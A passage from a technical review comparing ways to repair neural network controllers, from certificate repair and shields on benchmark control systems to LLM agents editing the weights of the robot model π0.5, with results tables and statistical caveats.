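The experiments add five obstacles, one after another, to each of four simulated systems: Mountain Car, a pendulum, and two standard control problems called B1 and B2. All 20 repairs succeeded, with a median time of 29 seconds and a maximum of 15.5 minutes. In 15 cases, the method needed only a new last layer for the certificate and could reuse the controller from the previous repair. Three cases needed a joint repair, and two needed retraining inside the box.

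Retraining the controller and certificate for the whole state space finished within two hours for only three of the 20 obstacles. In those three cases, the repair was on average 17.3 times as fast as retraining. The table shows the first obstacle in each system.

| System | Repair | Retraining inside the box | Global retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 222 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 197 s | 1,310 s |
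| Mountain Car | 322 s | 173 s | 1,114 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 637 s | Over 7,200 s |

Much of the advantage comes from working in a box, because retraining there succeeded for all 20 obstacles and never took more than 12 minutes. Reusing the old networks saved more time on most obstacles. But for the first obstacle in Mountain Car and in the pendulum, the method tried both quicker repairs and they failed, so retraining inside the box straight away would have taken less time.

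Repair also depends on the size of the box. When the box was built with 0.6 times the default margin, repair failed on all four systems, even with retraining. At 1.4 times the default margin, repair took between 92 seconds and more than 14 minutes, compared with 9 to 15 seconds at the default. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original ones.

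### Comparison with a shield

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield, which checks actions during operation and overrides unsafe ones. They used 200 runs with one, two and three obstacles in each system. The repaired controllers succeeded in every run. The shield succeeded in every run in ten of the 12 settings, and in 97% and 99% of runs in the other two.

Repair also took less total computing time than the shield in every setting. With three obstacles in B1, for example, repair took 96 seconds and the shield 573. But repair is computed once, at the start, while the shield needs more computing time with every run. If the shield takes the same time on each run, repair takes less time in total only after 33 to 180 runs, depending on the setting. For an obstacle that will be gone after ten runs, the shield takes less time. Lv and colleagues likewise limit their claim to lasting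 changes.

A shield can also act immediately, while repair takes time. A robot that meets a new crate has to stay safe until its repair is finished. Its owner could use a shield in the meantime, but the experiments did not test shielding and repair together.

### What the safety proof assumes

Of the three methods, only certificate repair guarantees that the system stays out of unsafe states. The guarantee depends on exact knowledge of the system's motion and the obstacle's position, and Lv and colleagues don't consider errors in either. It also covers only the moments when the controller makes a decision. For example, the robot on the rail could be at 1.8 m, 1.44 m and 1.15 m at successive decisions. None of these positions is inside the crate, which lies between 1.2 and 1.4 m, but a real robot would hit the crate while moving from 1.44 to 1.15 m. The designer has to enlarge the obstacle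 in the model to allow for movement between decisions.

A worn actuator changes how the system moves, so it can invalidate a certificate even if no obstacle has moved. Taheri and colleagues' guarantee covers worn actuators, but without a number for the band's width, we can't use it to show that a damaged robot will avoid a crate.

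## Large robot models: editing a few thousand weights to correct a recurring failure

The controllers in the safety proofs take a few numbers as input, such as a gap and a speed. A robot arm that puts objects in a basket has to work from camera images, and the networks that control such arms have billions of weights. In November 2026, several research groups corrected failures in these networks by rewriting some of the weights, without training.

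### From pictures and an instruction to movements

A vision-language-action model turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. Most of the experiments below use π0.5, a model with about 3.35 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) describes its two parts, which have 18 layers each. The first, a vision-language model, converts the pictures, the instruction and the state of the robot's joints into tokens and processes them together, so the vector for a patch of a picture can include information from the instruction. The second, the action expert, uses these results through attention. It starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a chunk of movements for the joints and gripper.

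A chunk has 10, 15 or 50 movements, depending on the version. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new pictures and computes the next chunk. Because each chunk starts from random numbers, the same network can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, even when the starting scene is identical. Scenes therefore can't be firmly sorted into a failing set and a passing set.

### Choosing which attention heads to train

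Information can be present in one part of such a model without affecting the robot's movements. Abbas and Seraj told π0.5 to stack a yellow block on a red one, near a Rubik's cube with a yellow face. In 48 of 63 attempts, the arm went for the Rubik's cube first. Activity in the vision-language model separated the yellow block from the Rubik's cube by 10 to 20 standard deviations. In the action expert, the separation was only 2 to 3, little more than the 1.7 expected by chance. Three edits that strengthened the signal didn't help. Each produced 21 successes in 64 attempts, compared with 28 before, and they suppressed the useful behavior of backing away from the Rubik's cube after touching it.

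In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) look for the attention heads that matter for a task and train only those. Attention heads are the units in each attention layer that determine which tokens to draw information from. The language part of π0.5 has 18 layers with 8 heads each, 144 in total.

The method needs 20 demonstrations of the task. For each moment in a demonstration, it finds the 10 to 40 moments in other demonstrations when a head's activity was most similar, and averages the demonstrator's actions at those moments. The closer this average is to the action at the original moment, the better the head's score. Suppose the demonstrator lowered the arm by 4 cm at the original moment. If the arm was lowered by 3, 4 and 5 cm at the most similar moments for one head, the average is exactly right. If it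 was lowered by 0, 1 and 8 cm at those for another head, the average is 3 cm and the squared error is 1 cm².

The selective method then trains the 20 best heads and the feed-forward blocks that go with them. It uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the fixed weights. The table compares this method with LoRA applied to all the heads, showing success rates over 40 attempts with a real robot arm. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5.

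| Task | π0, all heads | π0, 20 heads | π0.5, all heads | π0.5, 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a mug | 75% | 80% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Press a button hard | 45% | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| Pick up a cube | 75% | 90% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Put a cube in a bowl | 60% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Push a cup to a bowl | 10% | 17.5% | 20% | 27.5% |

Training 20 heads gave a better result than training all of them in nine of the ten comparisons, with 96% fewer trainable parameters. Many of the differences are only three or four attempts out of 40, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison. Mitra and colleagues also report that training 20 heads gave greater robustness to changes in lighting, marker shape and surrounding objects. But a different marker shape lowered success by 35 percentage points with 20 heads trained and 40 with all heads trained, and extra objects lowered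 it by 32.5 points in both cases. Most of the advantage in these two tests was therefore already there before the change.

The choice of heads made a large difference. Success on the marker task was 80% with the heads that had the best scores, but 15% with 20 heads selected by adding noise to each one and measuring the drop in performance. Causal tracing, which also uses noise, was a similarly poor guide to where to edit facts in language models. But training only the heads, without the feed-forward blocks, gave 10%, the same as π0.5 without further training. All the heads in a layer share one feed-forward block, so the choice of layers may have mattered more than the choice of heads.

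This method selects parts that are useful for the right action, whether or not they contributed to a failure. It also requires someone to demonstrate the right action 20 times.

### Writing a movement into silent neurons

Coelho and Solowjow (2026) use no demonstrations in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*. They use weight-space programming, Takehi and colleagues' term for having a language model read another network's weights and write new ones without gradient training. The language model in this Siemens study is Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent that can run π0.5 in the RoboTwin simulator, inspect the active neurons, change weights and test the result.

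A robot often fails by getting into the same stuck state. In one bell-pressing task, the closed gripper stops and hovers a few centimetres above the bell in about one run in ten. If the network's internal activity has a recognisable pattern in that state, a neuron can detect the pattern and add the missing movement.

The agent looked for neurons that the network wasn't using. The action expert has 73,728 of them in its feed-forward blocks, and only six, all in the last layer, were almost never active on the tasks checked. Each repair takes two of these neurons, one for each arm. It sets their incoming weights to respond to the stuck state and their outgoing weights to push the arm in the right direction. In simplified form,

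new movement = old movement + max(0, match − threshold) × correction,

where the match measures how closely the current activity resembles the stuck state. Suppose the match is 0.9 while the gripper hovers over the bell and never above 0.4 at other times. With a threshold of 0.5 and a correction of 5 cm downwards, the neuron lowers the gripper by 0.4 × 5 = 2 cm when it is stuck and does nothing otherwise.

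Two neurons have about 6,000 weights between them, or 0.0002% of the model. Six silent neurons are enough for three two-neuron repairs in one network, unless several repairs can share a neuron. A neuron that is silent on the tasks checked may be used in another task.

### Results on five tasks

Coelho and Solowjow chose four tasks in which π0.5 kept failing in the same way. They also used a version already fine-tuned for 30,000 steps on a fifth task, putting objects in a basket. The agent revised each edit on one set of scenes and confirmed it on another. The researchers then froze the edit and tested it on new scenes.

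| Task | Recurring failure | New scenes | Success before | Success after | Scenes fixed | Scenes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | The strike misses and the robot freezes | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell | The gripper hovers above the bell | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put an object in a basket | The gripper closes beside the object | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |
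| Put a can in a pot | The gripper holds the can too high and it twists out | 200 | 38% | 41% | – | – |
| Turn a switch | The gripper presses below the switch and jams | None | – | – | – | – |

The first three improvements are far too large to be due to chance. The 3-point gain with the can isn't statistically significant. That edit lowered the robot's approach as intended, but not far enough. No edit for the switch did well enough on the earlier scenes to reach the final test.

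The basket result is notable because ordinary training had already been tried. Missed grasps, in which the gripper touched the object but lifted nothing, fell from 84 to 12. On recorded inputs, the edit changed the arm's commands 180 to 280 times as much near an object as in any other phase. In closed loop, though, the edited model failed in 37 of the 342 scenes that the original had completed, or about 11%. The hammer edit caused failures in a similar share. An owner who can't accept such losses would need something like ISAR's rule against breaking any protected run.

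The agent needed four versions of the hammer repair. The first three either barely changed the robot's actions or caused new misses. With the final version, the robot recovered from 48% of its missed strikes, up from 22%.

### Random and reversed edits

Any disturbance might free a stuck robot, so Coelho and Solowjow ran two controls. In one, they made random edits of the same size, which had no consistent effect. In the other, they reversed the direction of the correction.

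The reversed bell edit lifted the gripper where the original lowered it. On the first 100 test scenes, hovering failures rose from 4 to 19 and successes fell from 91 to 64. With the reversed basket edit, the gripper closed about 5 cm short of the object instead of 3 cm, and successes fell from 70 to 34. The reversed hammer edit moved the hammer the wrong way and removed the gain.

These controls are good evidence that the edits work through the movement they add. Many of the experiments with car and engine controllers didn't test whether the chosen weights mattered. But the controls don't show that the edited neurons were involved in the original failure, because pushing a gripper away from its target would also make a robot with no fault perform worse.

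### An added correction is not a located fault

The silent neurons are very unlikely to have caused the failures, since they contributed almost nothing to any movement. A suspiciousness score would rank them at the bottom; the Ochiai score, for example, is exactly 0 for a neuron that is never active on a failing run. The agent located the stuck state, meaning the situation in which the robot fails and the activity that accompanies it. The weights that led the robot into that state are still there and have not been identified. In this respect the repair resembles one of REASSURE's patches, but it lacks REASSURE's proof.

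Other weight edits from the same month work in a similar way. According to Coelho and Solowjow, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues put state-dependent controllers into unused units of policies trained by imitation in *Repairing Robot Policies with Weight Space Programming*. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes language-model repairs of a network that had never learned to back up in Mountain Car. Every repair built a new controller inside the old network by turning one neuron into a detector of the car's direction and making the network always push that way, which is enough to build up momentum. The new signal overrode the trained neurons, and four of the five repairs disconnected them entirely.

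Changing one neuron can also remove a bad decision without clearly improving the robot's success rate. Abbas and Seraj gave another Claude Opus agent a three-cube stacking task in which the gripper sometimes closed on empty air above the stack. The agent rewrote one neuron in the last layer of the action expert to hold the gripper open in that situation. On 32 practice runs, these closures fell from 73 to 5. In the final test, successes rose only from 35 to 39 of 64, a difference that could be due to chance, because the robot still couldn't place the third cube precisely enough.

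Abbas and Seraj conclude that edits can fix decisions but can't supply a missing skill. The Siemens study conflicts with this less than it seems to, because its edits add only a movement of a few centimetres in a fixed direction, to a robot that already completes the task much of the time.

### Repairing a misread instruction

Some failures come from how an instruction is worded. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, tested a version of π0.5 that could turn on a stove when told to in the usual words, but picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source".

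A language model looks up each token in a table that holds one row of numbers per token. GPT-6 Astra found words that led to the wrong behaviour, such as "cooker" and "fermented", and moved their rows towards those of words the robot handled well, such as "stove" and "wine":

new row = (1 − α) × old row + α × target row.

With α at 1, the robot treats the word exactly like its target, and with α at 0.5, the word's new row is halfway between its old row and the target's. The best of three attempts changed 65 of 257,152 rows. On 765 reworded instructions, it raised success from 86.3% to 92.0%, fixing 48 runs and breaking 4. Moving the same rows by the same distances in random directions gave 85.2%.

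This edit has a guarantee that the Siemens edits lack. If an instruction contains none of the edited tokens, the network never reads the changed rows, so it must output the same actions for the same pictures and random numbers. All 430 test runs with such instructions ended as before. The guarantee doesn't cover instructions that contain an edited token, and a word that is a good synonym in one task may be ambiguous in another. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the edit with rewriting the instruction before giving it to the robot.

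Abbas and Seraj studied a different misreading. Given the instruction "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", π0.5 picked up the cube but dropped it before reaching the bowl. They replayed 21 of these failures with the same images and random numbers but different wordings. The robot still dropped the cube early in all 21 when they renamed the cube, but in only one to three when they placed "in the bowl" next to the cube in the instruction. The network had apparently applied those words only to the banana.

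Their repair copies the effect of the better wording into the weights. At six recorded releases, it measures how each layer's output differs between the two wordings, then uses a formula like MEMIT's to make the original wording produce that difference. The edit raised successes from 27 to 106 of 128 new runs, fixing 81 failed runs and breaking 2 that had succeeded. It also helped the robot pick up eyeglasses (from 22 to 44 of 64) and place a cube to the left of a bowl (from 8 to 36 of 64), but the robot still failed every time to place the cube to the right of the bowl.

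Abbas and Seraj then tried the repair in other parts of the model, with 64 new runs for each version:

| Place of the edit | Successes | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5 | – | – |
| Vision-language model | 55 | 50 | 0 |
| Action expert | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Both | 43 | 41 | 3 |
| Final output step | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Final output step, only in states like the premature releases | 30 | 28 | 3 |

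This is the best evidence among these studies that location matters. The researchers found where to make the repair by changing the input until the failure disappeared, and the repair worked best in the part that reads the instruction. Copying the repair further downstream had side effects. With the plain edit to the output step, the gripper closed in the first chunk of 94% of runs, before the arm had reached anything.

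The successful edit changed about 450 million stored values, most of them slightly, so it still doesn't identify a few faulty weights. The last row of the table comes from an agent that didn't know about the researchers' repair. The agent changed only 1,024 values, at the other end of the network, and achieved about half the gain. An owner who can change the instruction needs neither edit, because the unedited robot succeeded in 57 of 64 runs with the better wording.

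### Symptoms that look like causes

Zhang and colleagues also ran 13 editing sessions on other problems, including changed camera positions, new tasks and recovery from mistakes. In 12 of them, GPT-6 Astra tested its edits and kept none. The one edit it kept made no significant difference.

In one session, a comparison of failing and passing runs was misleading because the failed runs lasted longer, as the robot kept trying until time ran out. Of 178 failed runs, 141 contained at least six switches between opening and closing the gripper, which suggested that the switching caused the failures. But the gripper didn't switch more often per step in failed runs. An edit made the gripper reopen more often after closing on nothing, yet successes went from 213 to 208 of 352. A localisation method that counts events per run without correcting for run length could make the same mistake.

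### Reruns and a simpler remedy

Counts of fixed and broken runs are harder to interpret when the robot's behaviour is partly random. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, ran an unchanged π0.5 on the same hammer task in the same simulator, where it succeeded in 54% of runs. When they repeated runs from the same scene, 43.2% of those that had failed now succeeded, and 36.8% of those that had succeeded now failed. At those rates, running the unchanged network again on 200 scenes would "fix" about 40 and "break" about 40.

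The Siemens robot must have behaved less randomly, since only 54 of its 200 hammer scenes changed result after the edit. Of these, 41 were repairs and 13 were new failures. Chance should produce about equal numbers of each, and would give a split this uneven less than once in a thousand experiments. The gain is therefore real, but some of these changes may have nothing to do with the edit. Rerunning the original network would show how many results change without it, but Coelho and Solowjow don't report such a test.

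Chance can also hide small improvements. Abbas and Seraj found that about a third of paired results changed between runs of identical weights. They calculated that a test with 128 pairs can reliably detect a change of about 14 percentage points, and one with 256 pairs a change of about 10. The 3-point gain from the can edit, measured on 200 scenes, may be real, but a test of that size couldn't confirm it.

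Sheng and colleagues also tried a remedy that requires no diagnosis. If the robot hasn't finished the hammer task by step 148, a short script moves the arm back to its position 120 steps earlier and lets π0.5 try again. This raised the success rate by 15.3 points, about as much as the 14 points from the Siemens edit. Pausing the arm instead changed the rate by less than two points, so the gain seems to come from the second attempt. The two studies may have used different arms or versions of π0.5, and moving the arm back gave no detectable gain on three other tasks. Still, a more complicated repair should have to do better than this script.

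### Simulators and safety

None of the edits to π0.5 comes with a proof of safety. ReachECO's proofs need equations for the plant and a grid over a few state variables, but π0.5 reads thousands of pixels. The tests mostly record whether the robot completed its task. They don't show whether the arm hit something on the way, which could happen if an added movement is triggered in the wrong state.

All the weight edits to π0.5 described here were tested only in simulation. The Siemens agent used the simulator's exact measurements to identify each failure, for example that the hammer landed 2 to 4.5 cm from the block. The finished edit does not need these measurements, but identifying a new failure on a real robot would require other sensors or manual measurement. Real lighting and friction may also change the pattern that triggers the correction or the size of the movement needed.

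A much smaller network with edited weights has controlled a real machine. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) started with a 253-weight steering network trained for a tractor with quick steering. The real tractor's steering had more than twice the delay and responded much more slowly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable each repaired the network using 25 simulated evaluations. One edited the existing controller, while the other replaced it with its own. Both repaired controllers then steered the real tractor without human intervention, with errors about as large as those of a standard steering method. Gradient training was more accurate but needed far more simulation.

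Because the network is small and the tractor's motion is well understood, Oksanen could also check the edits against equations for the tractor and controller together, linearised around normal driving.
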